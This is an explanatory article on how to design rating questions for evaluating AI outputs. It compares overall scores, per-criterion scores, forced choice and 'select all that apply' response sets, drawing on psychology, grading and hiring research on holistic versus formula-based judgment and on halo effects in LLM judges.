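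The one-number summary that He and colleagues offer for comparing judges gives little or no weight to heavily disputed items. An item's weight is the average distance between a random score and the human scores, minus the average distance between the humans' own scores, with a minimum of zero. If random scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, an item with human scores of 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one with 4, 4 and 3 has 0.67, and one with 1, 3 and 5 has 0. In the commit-message benchmark, low-consensus items make up half of the "why" judgments but only 17% of the weight. This weighting is reasonable for measuring whether a judge matches people where they agree, but the resulting number shows little about the disputed items. The researchers therefore recommend publishing every rater's scores and keeping human review for contested items.

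## Choosing what to ask raters

Keeping every rater's answer helps only if the question lets raters give an informative one. A rater who must pick one of two outputs cannot report being undecided, and no later analysis can recover that indecision from the answer.

The table compares five formats for one rater who is torn over the earlier example's answer (d), which is accurate but long-winded. Where a format needs a second answer, the rater compares (d) with (a), which is middling at everything.

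| Question | What the torn rater might answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, 1 to 5 | 3 | Whether the rater was torn or unimpressed |
| A score for each criterion | Accuracy 5, concision 1 | How much each criterion counts |
| Which answer is better? | (d), or just as easily (a) | Whether the choice was close, and why |
| Which is better, and by how much? Ties allowed | Tie | Whether the answers were alike or good in different ways |
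| Tick every verdict you find reasonable | "(d) is better" and "(a) is better" | Why both verdicts seemed reasonable |

Labels for strength of preference, such as "slight" and "significant" in MultiPref, separate close calls from clear ones. A tie is still ambiguous, because two answers can be equally good in every respect or each be better in different respects. An evaluator could offer two kinds of tie, "about the same" and "each better in its own way", with almost no extra effort.

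### Criterion scores give choices, but choices don't give criterion scores

An evaluator who has a score for each criterion can combine them to work out which answer wins, and can change the weights later without going back to the raters. Suppose answer X scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for concision, while Y scores 3 for both. With equal weights, X wins by 3.5 to 3. If concision counts three times as much as accuracy, Y wins by 3 to 2.75.

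An evaluator can't recover scores on each criterion from a rater's overall choice between two answers. With two criteria on a five-point scale, each answer has 25 possible combinations of scores, so a pair of answers has 625. Even if the evaluator knows that the rater weighs the criteria equally, the choice "X is better" is consistent with 270 of them. X may be excellent and Y good, or both may be terrible. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to thousands of choices doesn't solve this, because it gives each answer a single strength, which is another overall score.

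However, a choice calculated from criterion scores may differ from the one the rater would have made directly. The rater may care about something that none of the criteria covers, or may notice a fault only when the two answers are side by side. *TrustJudge* found that even a judge's overall scores can conflict with its choices. Asking raters to choose between the answers is safer if the purpose is to predict which one users will pick.

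### Why the middle of a scale is ambiguous

Psychologists who study attitudes have worked on a similar problem for decades. They say a person is ambivalent when they evaluate the same thing both positively and negatively, which corresponds to within-rater conflict here. On a scale from bad to good, a person with strong feelings both ways and a person with no feelings at all will both mark the middle. Priester and Petty (1996) give the example of Hamlet, whose "neutral" answer to a question about suicide would leave out most of what he thinks.

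In *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) asked 45 people, nearly all students, to rate robots and staplers on a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). The averages were almost identical, at 5.89 for robots and 5.80 for staplers. The same people then answered three questions about whether they had conflicting thoughts, felt indecisive or had mixed feelings. On these questions, also scored up to 9, robots averaged 5.70 and staplers 2.99. The participants were torn about robots and had no strong views on staplers, but the first scale could not show the difference.

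The experiment followed *Let's not be indifferent about neutrality* (2016), which found the same pattern for 29 pictures from a collection that researchers use to evoke emotions. Viewers rated all the pictures as neutral on a scale from negative to positive, but how conflicted they felt varied widely from picture to picture.

An overall rating of an AI answer from 1 to 5 has the same weakness, and a criterion score can have it too. A 3 for accuracy might mean that an answer is vaguely right throughout, or that half of it is exactly right and the other half is false. Splitting accuracy into narrower criteria, or asking separately about its strengths and faults, would distinguish the two cases.

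### Separate scales for good and bad points

In 1972, Kaplan proposed the second remedy, which is to ask people to rate how positive something is considering only its positive side, and then how negative it is considering only its negative side. For an AI answer, the questions could be "Ignoring its faults, how good are this answer's strengths?" and "Ignoring its strengths, how serious are its faults?"

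Researchers usually combine the two ratings into an index of ambivalence. The most common one, according to *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database*, is a formula that Thompson, Zanna and Griffin endorsed in 1995:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The index averages the positive rating, P, and the negative rating, N, then subtracts the gap between them. On scales from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very), an indifferent rater who gives P = N = 1 has an index of 1 − 0 = 1, and a torn rater who gives P = N = 4 has an index of 4 − 0 = 4. Kaplan's original formula uses P + N instead of the average.

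| Good points (P) | Bad points (N) | Thompson, Zanna and Griffin | Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Each formula gives the same score to some very different raters. Kaplan's doubles the lower rating, so an enthusiast (4 and 1) and someone who doesn't care (1 and 1) both score 2. The later formula takes one and a half times the lower rating and subtracts half the higher one. It separates those two raters, but it gives 1 both to the indifferent rater and to one who sees great strengths and a minor fault (4 and 2). An evaluator should therefore keep both ratings and use the combined score only to sort items.

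#### How well the index measures conflict

One test of the index is whether people who score high on it say they feel torn. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, reports that correlations between such formulas and self-reported ambivalence ranged from 0.21 to 0.52 in earlier work, with a median of 0.42. In his own experiment, 100 German students each read four traits of an imaginary person, which were all good, all bad or mixed. The Thompson, Zanna and Griffin index correlated at 0.62 with the students' reports of mixed feelings and contradictory beliefs, the highest of the six formulas he compared.

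Riketta also checked whether the measures distinguished between the descriptions. The index was reliably higher for descriptions with two good and two bad traits than for one-sided ones, but it did not reliably separate the balanced descriptions from those with three traits of one kind and one of the other. Asking students directly about their mixed feelings did separate these, though it was less successful at separating the three-to-one descriptions from the one-sided ones. The description a student read explained only 17% of the variation in the index and 16% in the direct reports. Neither measure is precise enough to determine one rater's view of one answer, but either could help to find answers that give many raters mixed feelings.

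Locke and Braun (2009) make a more serious objection in *Ambivalence versus Valence*. The formula contains several assumptions about how good and bad points combine, and researchers who use only the final number never test them. The index can also measure something simpler than intended, because among people whose positive rating is higher than their negative one, it rises and falls mainly with the negative rating.

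They showed this with 286 American students, who rated their attitudes to six activities and reported how often they did them. Students with a higher ambivalence index tended to exercise and give blood less, but to drink and cheat more. For exercise, the index mostly measured dislike, because students with a mainly positive view outnumbered those with a mainly negative one by 51 to 1. For cheating, the ratio was 1 to 29, and the index mostly measured liking. These results therefore don't show that ambivalence itself discourages good behaviour or encourages bad behaviour. The two separate ratings predicted every activity better than the index did, and a simple model in which each rating had an independent effect was sufficient.

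Similarly, if raters mostly like a strong AI model's answers, a list of the "most ambivalent" answers would largely be a list of those with the most faults. The evaluator can avoid this by looking at both ratings, or by asking raters directly whether they felt torn. In Stapels and Eyssel's experiment, robots and staplers differed more on the direct questions than on the index (standardised differences of 1.41 and 0.50). None of these experiments involved people rating AI outputs, so an evaluator should pilot the questions first.

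### Forced choice and "select all that apply"

Some raters find more than one verdict reasonable because the question can be read in more than one way. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on who is speaking to whom, and whether an answer is helpful can depend on how much detail the reader wants. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compare forced choice, in which a rater selects one option, with "response sets", in which the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable.

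Their model explains how forced choice distorts the record. Each rater has a set of options that he or she would endorse after careful thought. Lapses of attention can change this set, and the form then makes the rater choose one option from it. In symbols:

forced-choice shares = F × (E × shares of raters holding each set)

E is a table of the probabilities that an error turns one set into another, and F is a table of the probabilities that a rater with a given set picks each option.

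Suppose 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic, and nobody makes an error. Thirty find only "toxic" reasonable, 30 find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 40 find both reasonable. If everyone must choose one label and those 40 give the writer the benefit of the doubt, the result is 30 votes for "toxic" and 70 for "not toxic". If those 40 choose "toxic" to be cautious, the result is 70 votes for "toxic" and 30 for "not toxic". The totals differ only because the 40 broke the tie differently, since everyone's opinion of the comment is the same in both cases.

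The votes alone cannot reveal the original opinions. A result of 30 to 70 could come from 30 people who are sure that the comment is toxic and 70 who are sure that it isn't. It could also come from 30 who are sure that it is toxic, 30 who are sure that it isn't, and 40 undecided people who all choose "not toxic", or from many other mixtures. With "select all that apply", the 40 undecided people tick both boxes, so each box gets 70 ticks.

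This matters when an evaluator chooses an LLM judge by checking its verdicts against people's. Suppose that the 40 undecided people chose "not toxic" when they had to pick one option, and that the evaluator runs two LLM judges on the comment many times. Judge A ticks the same mixture of boxes as the people, but it always picks "toxic" when it finds both options reasonable and has to choose. Judge B ticks only "toxic" 30% of the time and only "not toxic" 70% of the time. B matches the people's forced choices exactly and A is far off, so the usual check selects B. Now suppose that a website removes any comment that at least half of people think could reasonably be called toxic. It should remove this comment, since 70% of people ticked "toxic". Judge A would remove it, but judge B would wrongly keep it, because B ticks "toxic" only 30% of the time.

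In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by validation against forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though on some tasks forced choices also led to a good judge. They measured performance by how well a judge matched people's decisions about what to filter, or how accurately it estimated the number of outputs with a property such as toxicity.

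Language models also differ greatly in how they choose a single verdict. In a test on the fluency of summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that rated a summary "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent". The estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. One common measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this task, but using GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

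The evidence about human raters is weaker. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate the raters' response sets by trying a range of rates at which people might have accepted the other option, based on rates measured in language models. People may behave differently from language models. The researchers' model also assumes that everyone with the same response set breaks ties in the same way, which would fail if half the undecided raters were cautious moderators and the other half were strong supporters of free speech.

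The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. If that is impractical, the researchers recommend response sets, in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable. An evaluator who already has many forced choices can collect both kinds of answer for a small sample, estimate how raters choose among several reasonable options, and correct the rest. In the researchers' simulations, 100 such paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. The method applies to questions with a short list of options, not to scores from 1 to 100.

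### Does asking about criteria change the overall score?

An evaluator can ask for an overall score and criterion scores on the same form, but answering one question may change the answer to the other. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, tested this on 257 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 8. Experienced teachers scored the essays from 1 to 6, overall and on six criteria: ideas, organisation, voice, sentence fluency, word choice and conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation). Some groups gave the overall score first, some gave the criterion scores first, and others gave only one kind of score.

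| Mean score | Criteria first | Overall first | One kind only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Organisation | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| Conventions | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Average of six criteria | 3.11 | 2.86 | 2.81 |

The mean overall score was almost the same when teachers gave it before the criterion scores as when they gave only an overall score, but it was about a fifth of a point higher when they scored the criteria first. Singer and LeMahieu suggest that teachers look for enough evidence to justify a score, and that going through six criteria helps them find merits they would otherwise have missed. Scores for conventions did not change, perhaps because teachers judge conventions by counting errors. One teacher who was recorded thinking aloud and scored the criteria first gave two pages of reasoning about them and a single sentence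 about the overall score.

Only six teachers scored the criteria first, compared with 28 who gave the overall score first, so a few generous markers among the six could account for the whole difference. The criterion scores support this explanation. Until they reached the overall score, the criteria-first teachers were doing nearly the same job as those who scored only criteria, yet they gave 3.22 for ideas where the others gave 2.88. Scoring order can hardly explain that gap. The overall score was also about a tenth of a point below the average criterion score, whichever came first. The paper's significance tests don't rule this explanation out, because they treat the essays as the sample and don't account for how few teachers there were.

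Consumer ratings provide better evidence. *When the Stars Shine Too Bright* (Schneider, Weinmann and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments, with 17 conditions, in which people rated restaurants, short films or universities. Some gave only an overall rating, and others also rated particular qualities. Compared with the first group, the second tended to give higher overall ratings when the average of the criterion ratings was high, and lower ones when it was low. Both the choice and number of criteria made a difference.

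The explanation is that rating a quality brings it to mind, so it has more influence on the overall verdict. Schneider and colleagues criticise a different, earlier account of why restaurants had higher overall ratings on TripAdvisor, where diners also rated particular qualities, than on Yelp, where they did not. That account holds that detailed ratings help diners choose restaurants that suit them, which should only raise overall ratings. In the experiments, overall ratings moved in both directions.

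The list of criteria on a form can affect the overall score raters give an AI output. If the form asks about grammar, politeness and layout, which current models nearly always get right, raters would probably give a higher overall score to an answer with a false central claim. Asking about sources and originality instead might lower that answer's score. Overall scores from forms with different criteria are therefore not comparable, even if the overall question is worded identically.

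Schneider and colleagues suggest that rating sites test many combinations of criteria, or drop the overall question altogether. Dropping it would stop an evaluator from finding out how raters weigh the criteria, which is the only difference between answers (c) and (d) in the earlier example. Asking for the overall score before showing the criteria is a better compromise. However, recording a first impression may influence the criterion scores that follow, a problem known as halo. An overall score given first is also not obviously more accurate, because going through the criteria may remind a rater of something important. If there are enough raters, the evaluator can ask half for the overall score first and half for the criterion scores first, then measure the difference.

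### What each format costs

An overall score suits short outputs best, because it is the quickest to give. Singer and LeMahieu observed that teachers scored much faster overall than by criterion, though they did not measure the times. The difference matters less when outputs take longer to read. Suppose each score takes 20 seconds. For an answer that takes 20 seconds to read, adding six criterion scores to an overall score quadruples the total time, from 40 seconds to 160. For a report that takes ten minutes to read, it adds only 19%. Criterion scores therefore add relatively little time when experts already spend a long time on each output, as the professionals in *GDPval* did, though hard criteria will take longer than 20 seconds each. Criterion scores are most useful to a developer who needs to know what to fix.

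Raters who choose between two answers don't need to agree on what a 4 means. A harsh rater and a generous one can disagree about every score and still prefer the same answer. But each choice requires reading two answers, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Scoring 20 answers takes 20 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 190. Evaluators therefore usually collect only some of the pairs and use a statistical model to estimate the full ranking. Marking a tie or the strength of a preference takes seconds, so there is seldom a good reason to omit these options, as long as the instructions explain what counts as a tie.

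Rating good and bad points separately adds one question to an overall score, as does asking directly about mixed feelings. Either is worth adding when many scores fall in the middle of the scale. Response sets take more thought because the rater has to consider every option instead of stopping at the first acceptable one, and Guerdan and colleagues warn that this may raise the cost of each rating. They suit questions that can be read in several ways, such as those about toxicity. An evaluator on a tight budget can use the quick format for every item and the fuller one for a random sample of about 100, which is enough to estimate how often raters who gave a 3 or a forced vote were torn.

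## Whether people judge better overall or criterion by criterion

Criterion scores show what needs fixing, but that doesn't mean they measure quality more accurately than an overall score does. When the two differ, the gap doesn't show which one is wrong, so researchers need a standard outside the rating. They have used three: later outcomes, values an experimenter set in advance, and the scores of other raters working independently.

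A later outcome is the most convincing standard if it is closely tied to what the raters were judging. Patients' survival can test ratings of how severe a disease looks under a microscope, though survival also depends on things the slide doesn't show. When an experimenter sets the true value, the right answer is certain, but this is possible only for artificial objects. Agreement between raters is the easiest standard to apply, and it is often the only one available for essays or AI answers. It shows whether a method's scores are repeatable, but not whether they are right.

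### Biopsies and survival

The best-known test against a later outcome is Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that had until then been untreatable and fatal. As Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) describe it in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, pathologists rated slides of patients' biopsies on nine features they considered relevant to severity, and gave each slide an overall severity rating. Einhorn developed formulas that predicted survival time from the feature ratings and then validated them.

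*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the correlations between the pathologists' overall ratings and the survival times of 193 patients were all virtually zero, and some were in the wrong direction. The formulas had a modest but statistically significant relation to survival. The pathologists had therefore recorded useful information about the slides that their overall ratings did not reflect. A lack of information cannot explain why the overall ratings failed to predict survival, because the pathologists could see everything on the slide, including features outside the nine.

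However, the comparison favoured the formulas in one respect. Einhorn set their weights using the patients' actual survival times, while the pathologists had to rely on their own beliefs about which features mattered. If a feature that looked like a bad sign was associated with longer survival, a formula could count it in the patient's favour. People who evaluate AI answers seldom have an outcome like survival for setting the weights, so they cannot expect all of this benefit.

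### Two claims: people observe well, and they combine badly

Dawes concludes from such studies that experts in general are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. This conclusion contains two claims, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

Whether people observe well depends on what they have to observe. Einhorn's pathologists rated features visible on a slide. *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement* adds support from a 1990 experiment with videotaped lectures, in which breaking the rating into simpler judgments increased both accuracy and agreement between raters.

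By contrast, interviewers' ratings failed to predict which prisoners would fail on parole in a Pennsylvania study described by Dawes and colleagues. The interviewers rated prisoners on their prospects under supervision, their risk of future crime, their risk of dangerous crime and their potential for assault. The parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of its 743 final decisions. About a quarter of the people released failed within a year, for example by committing a crime or absconding. The largest correlation between any of the ratings and failure was 0.06. Three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of recent violations of prison rules) together had a correlation of 0.22 with failure, which is still weak.

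Splitting a judgment into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. The interviewers had separate criteria, but each was a forecast that required them to combine everything they knew about the prisoner, so rating "risk of future crime" was close to giving an overall verdict. For AI outputs, "trustworthiness" has the same weakness, whereas a rater can check whether the cited source supports the claim.

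The evidence that people combine information badly is stronger. One way to test it is to take a judge's past verdicts, work out a formula that imitates them, and then use the formula in the judge's place. Dawes compares how well judges and their imitations predicted the right answer in five studies:

| Task | Judges' average correlation | Imitations' average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Telling neurosis from psychosis using a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 |
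| Predicting students' grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Predicting students' grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Predicting how teachers would later rate graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Estimating values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 |

A formula that imitates a judge contains no knowledge that the judge lacks. Its advantage is that it applies the same weights every time, while the judge's weights vary from case to case. Dawes also found that formulas with random weights did about as well as the imitations, as long as each weight had the right sign. So the judges' particular weights contributed little, and consistency mattered more.

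Dawes knew of one published exception. In a study by Libby (1976), 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the time, compared with 72% for formulas modeled on their judgments. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, several of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the formulas then predicted better than the officers they were modeled on. When accuracy is this close, the way an evaluator codes the information can determine whether the person or the formula does better.

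### Hiring and admissions

Hiring and admissions offer another test of how well people combine information, because employers and universities can later check how the people they chose performed. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers 25 samples from 17 studies. In each sample, experts made an overall judgment of applicants or students, and a formula combined information about them to predict the same outcome. The formula used no information that the experts lacked, though the experts often had more. The table gives average correlations with the outcome.

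| Outcome | Formula | Experts' overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic measures | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50% higher, but the practical difference is smaller. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.44 means two random applicants will be put in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 59% for a correlation of 0.28. An employer making hundreds of appointments would benefit from the extra six percentage points, but neither method reliably predicts how a single applicant will perform.

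The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 individual comparisons. Some of that advantage is not real, because weights fitted to one group of people usually work less well on the next. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. But in eight of the comparisons the formula gave every score equal weight, so there were no weights to fit, and it still beat the experts in all eight. This is encouraging for evaluators of AI outputs, who usually have to choose weights without outcome data.

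The one reversal came from a 1964 study of 38 students, in which teachers' ratings predicted later achievement better than the formula did, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.54. With so few students, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The teachers also had a measure of achievement that the formula left out.

Results from other fields are similar but less dramatic. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) reviewed studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judgment on average. Formulas were substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis).

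All this evidence is about how to combine scores, and it applies only partly to a rater filling in a form. In hiring studies, the separate scores often come from tests, interviews and work exercises on different occasions. When one rater scores an AI answer on six criteria in a single sitting, the same misreading or bad mood can affect all six scores.

### Agreement between raters, and what raters prefer

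When there is no later outcome to check scores against, researchers can still compare how repeatable each method's scores are. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had refused to adopt criterion ratings for grant proposals because nobody had tested them on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports such a test at scientific conventions, where participants rated presentations either with one overall score or with a score for each of five criteria.

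In four of six sessions, raters agreed more when they rated by criterion. Three of those differences were statistically significant, as was the difference across all six sessions. In a second experiment, with posters, raters again agreed more when they rated by criterion, but not significantly. The criterion ratings also had a smaller variance in 35 of 43 sessions, which would happen by chance about twice in 100,000 tries if the two methods were equivalent and the sessions independent.

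Such a result could occur without better judgment, because averaging several ratings cancels some random error whatever the questions are. Suppose two raters' single scores correlate at 0.3. If each rater could score each presentation five times, with independent errors each time, their averages would correlate at 0.68. Real criterion scores share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller, but some of it would come simply from asking more questions. Averages also vary less than single scores, so a smaller variance is weak evidence of accuracy.

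Combining criterion scores by formula also removes weighting disagreement from the total. In the earlier example of answer (c), all six raters gave 5 for accuracy and 1 for concision but split over the verdict. A formula with equal weights gives every rater a total of 3, so the totals agree perfectly. The raters still disagree about how much concision matters, but the evaluator has made that decision for them by choosing the weights.

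In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (2010), Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues tested whether people's ratings match their own choices. Participants rated colleges described by four characteristics, both overall and on each characteristic, and chose between pairs of colleges. The researchers then combined the separate ratings, with and without weighting them by the importance participants gave each characteristic.

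The combined ratings followed the four characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did, which is almost inevitable because the combined ratings contain nothing else. The comparison with paired choices is more informative, because choosing between two colleges is itself an overall judgment and might be expected to match the overall ratings better. The combined ratings were closer to the choices when there were 10 colleges but not when there were 60, so their advantage may not carry over to evaluators with long lists of outputs.

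Participants in all three of the 2010 experiments preferred giving overall ratings. The researchers suspected that overall ratings make it easier to include appealing but illegitimate considerations. In their third experiment, on job applicants, participants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics when they rated by criterion, which is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it. People may also prefer overall ratings because they are quicker, or because a criterion form leaves out something they care about. Raters who dislike a form may not fill it in as its designer intended.

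None of these experiments used AI outputs, but an early comparison in machine translation did. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared crowd workers' scores for translations with experts' error-by-error annotation and found that the two produced different rankings of translation systems. Because both the raters and the methods differed, this comparison cannot by itself show that marking errors works better than scoring overall. Testing that requires the same translators, or equally skilled ones, to rate in both ways.

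### Sadler's case for overall judgment

The most thorough objection to criterion scoring comes from education. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) considers student work with no single right answer, such as essays, designs and professional performances, and argues that adding up scores on a fixed list of criteria gives many such works the wrong grade, even if the marker makes no mistakes.

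Experienced markers sometimes judge a work brilliant although it is not outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it scores well on all of them. Sometimes they can trace that judgment to a quality the criteria leave out. They must then either count the quality, which breaks the promise to grade by the published criteria, or ignore it and give a grade they believe is wrong.

A longer list would not solve this. Published lists for written work usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler collected more than 50 from such lists and did not consider the collection complete. Some qualities become apparent only when a work displays them, and experts may recognise others that they cannot put into words.

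How a work's qualities combine can also matter. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, any of which might make a work better or worse than its separate scores suggest, and adding up the scores leaves out all of these effects. It also lets polish make up for a failure to address the task, when a sensible marker would then treat polish as irrelevant.

Sadler does not accept that the research on formulas settles the matter. A bankruptcy prediction can be checked against what happens, but an essay's grade cannot be checked in this way, and the weights on a marking form are chosen rather than estimated from data. These are good reasons not to apply the hiring results directly to essays or AI answers. The lack of an outside standard also limits Sadler's own case, because a marker who finds a work better than its total suggests cannot prove that the total is wrong.

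Sadler's account of research comparing experts with formulas is too generous to experts. It describes the results as mixed, with experts consistently outperforming formulas in some situations. Sixteen years earlier, Dawes and colleagues put the number of comparisons at nearly 140 and repeated Meehl's conclusion that hardly half a dozen studies showed even a weak tendency in the expert's favour. Sadler's evidence about markers comes from conversations with academics. It shows that totals and overall impressions sometimes disagree, but not how often or which is usually more accurate. Sadler also concedes that fatigue, bias, and the work a marker has previously read distort overall grades, though they probably distort scores on separate criteria too.

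### When an unlisted quality matters

An overall rating can reflect qualities the rubric leaves out, but it also reflects the rater's inconsistency. Which method is more accurate depends on which effect is larger. As a rough guide, the median correlation between two readers in the 1961 study of college papers was 0.31. If we treat what the readers had in common as the true quality and the rest as error, one reader's overall grade captures 31% of the variation in quality. Error-free criterion scores would do worse only if qualities missing from the rubric accounted for more than 69% of that variation.

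The average of 20 such readers' overall grades would capture about 90%, so unlisted qualities would need to account for only 10%. Adding raters averages out their inconsistency but cannot restore a criterion that is missing from the form. Overall ratings therefore compare worst with criterion scores when there is a single rater, and improve relative to them as raters are added. Real criterion scores also contain errors, which lowers both thresholds. Some of what this calculation treats as error was a real difference in taste.

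In medicine, raters have sometimes benefited from seeing more than the formula included. Dawes and colleagues discuss a study in which an intensive care doctor made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, so the study did not compare two ways of using the same information. A later version of the system predicted survival until discharge better than such judgments did. When raters notice something important that a form omits, the evaluator can often add it.

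Unlisted strengths may also matter less than they first seem to a rater. At the University of Oregon, Dawes tested a rule that rejected graduate applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a threshold. He told the admissions committee that the rule was in force, but secretly sent it any rejected applicant who seemed to have a special strength. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, some applicant above the threshold had a comparable strength. The test is limited because Dawes chose the exceptions himself and nobody could observe how the rejected applicants would have performed.

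The best evidence in Sadler's favour comes from structured job interviews. *Making decisions from an interview* (2000) uses a large database that includes interview ratings and a relevant outcome. Combining the interviewers' separate ratings by formula predicted the outcome better than their global judgments did, but using both was most accurate. The global judgments may have captured qualities that the separate ratings missed, or they may simply have averaged out some error by adding one more measurement.

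By contrast, Kuncel and colleagues report that experts' judgments typically add little or nothing to a formula that combines the same information well. The interviewers had met the person, which gave them a chance to notice something new. A rater has the same chance after reading an AI answer, but not after seeing only a table of its criterion scores.

It is safer to give the overall score a fixed weight alongside the criteria than to let raters overrule the formula. Dawes and colleagues describe the few experiments in which people saw a formula's result and could change it, and the changes made the predictions worse. In one, participants picked baseball's most valuable player from among the candidates, knowing that the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule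 less often.

### When the way parts fit together matters

A simple sum of criteria can track overall value closely even when the criteria interact. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961), people estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, elongation and greyness, and learned the right answer after each attempt. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its three properties in pairs and adding the products, so the value consisted entirely of interactions. Dawes reports that the participants' estimates correlated with the true values at 0.84, while the sum of the three properties correlated with them at 0.97.

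Adding the properties works here because more of any property always increases the value. An ellipse with properties of 4, 4 and 3 is worth 16 + 12 + 12, or 40, and one with 5, 5 and 1 is worth 35. Both have a sum of 11, so adding ranks them equally. But it still ranks both above an ellipse with 3, 3 and 3, which has a sum of 9 and is worth 27.

Adding up criterion scores works badly when a quality is good in some answers and harmful in others. For example, a confident tone is welcome in a correct answer, but it makes the error in a wrong answer more dangerous.

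| Answer | Accuracy | Confidence | Sum | Sensible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Right but hesitant | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong but confident | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The confident error gets the same total as the hesitant truth and a higher total than the hesitant error. A rater giving an overall score would probably avoid this mistake. The evaluator can again fix the form, this time by replacing "confidence" with "is as confident as the evidence allows", for which a higher score is always better. Dawes thinks human expertise is most useful in this kind of coding.

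Sadler suggests a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is adequate. Nobody should be able to find an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on all of them but poor overall. An evaluator can apply this test in practice by collecting both overall and criterion-by-criterion scores and reading the outputs for which they differ most. If several raters independently give the same reason for the difference, that reason belongs on the form as a new criterion.

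Comparing the total of the criterion scores with the overall grade can reveal missing criteria only if raters don't adjust the scores to match the grade they think the work deserves. Sadler reports that markers commonly do this, and cites an older observation that beginners may decide the total first and then divide it among the criteria. An evaluator who received scores produced in either way would find no discrepancies and might wrongly conclude that the list of criteria was complete.

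## Testing whether criterion scores carry separate information

A marker who decides the total first and then divides it among the criteria makes only one judgment. Raters can do much the same unintentionally. Someone who likes an answer may score it high for accuracy, clarity and concision without checking any of them closely. This is the halo effect, in which a general impression influences all the criterion scores and makes them more alike. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) credits the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1920 paper "A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings".

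According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), LLM judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. If false claims lower an answer's clarity score as well as its accuracy score, for example, a developer who trusts the scores may rewrite prose that was already clear.

### Why correlated scores do not prove halo

Criterion scores can also correlate because the qualities themselves tend to occur together. People who organise an essay well tend to spell well, and a stronger model tends to give answers that are both more accurate and clearer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay scoring, found average correlations between criteria of 0.48 to 0.79 for LLM judges and 0.54 to 0.74 for trained people, who scored different essays. Sunkavalli attributes these correlations mainly to real links between writing skills and does not count them as evidence of halo.

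Scores from two independent raters help separate the two causes. Suppose two people each score 200 answers for accuracy and clarity. The two people's accuracy scores correlate at 0.5, and so do their clarity scores. Within each person's scores, accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.6, but one person's accuracy scores correlate at only 0.3 with the other's clarity scores. One person's passing impression cannot affect the other's scores, so about half of the 0.6 comes from having the same person give both scores.

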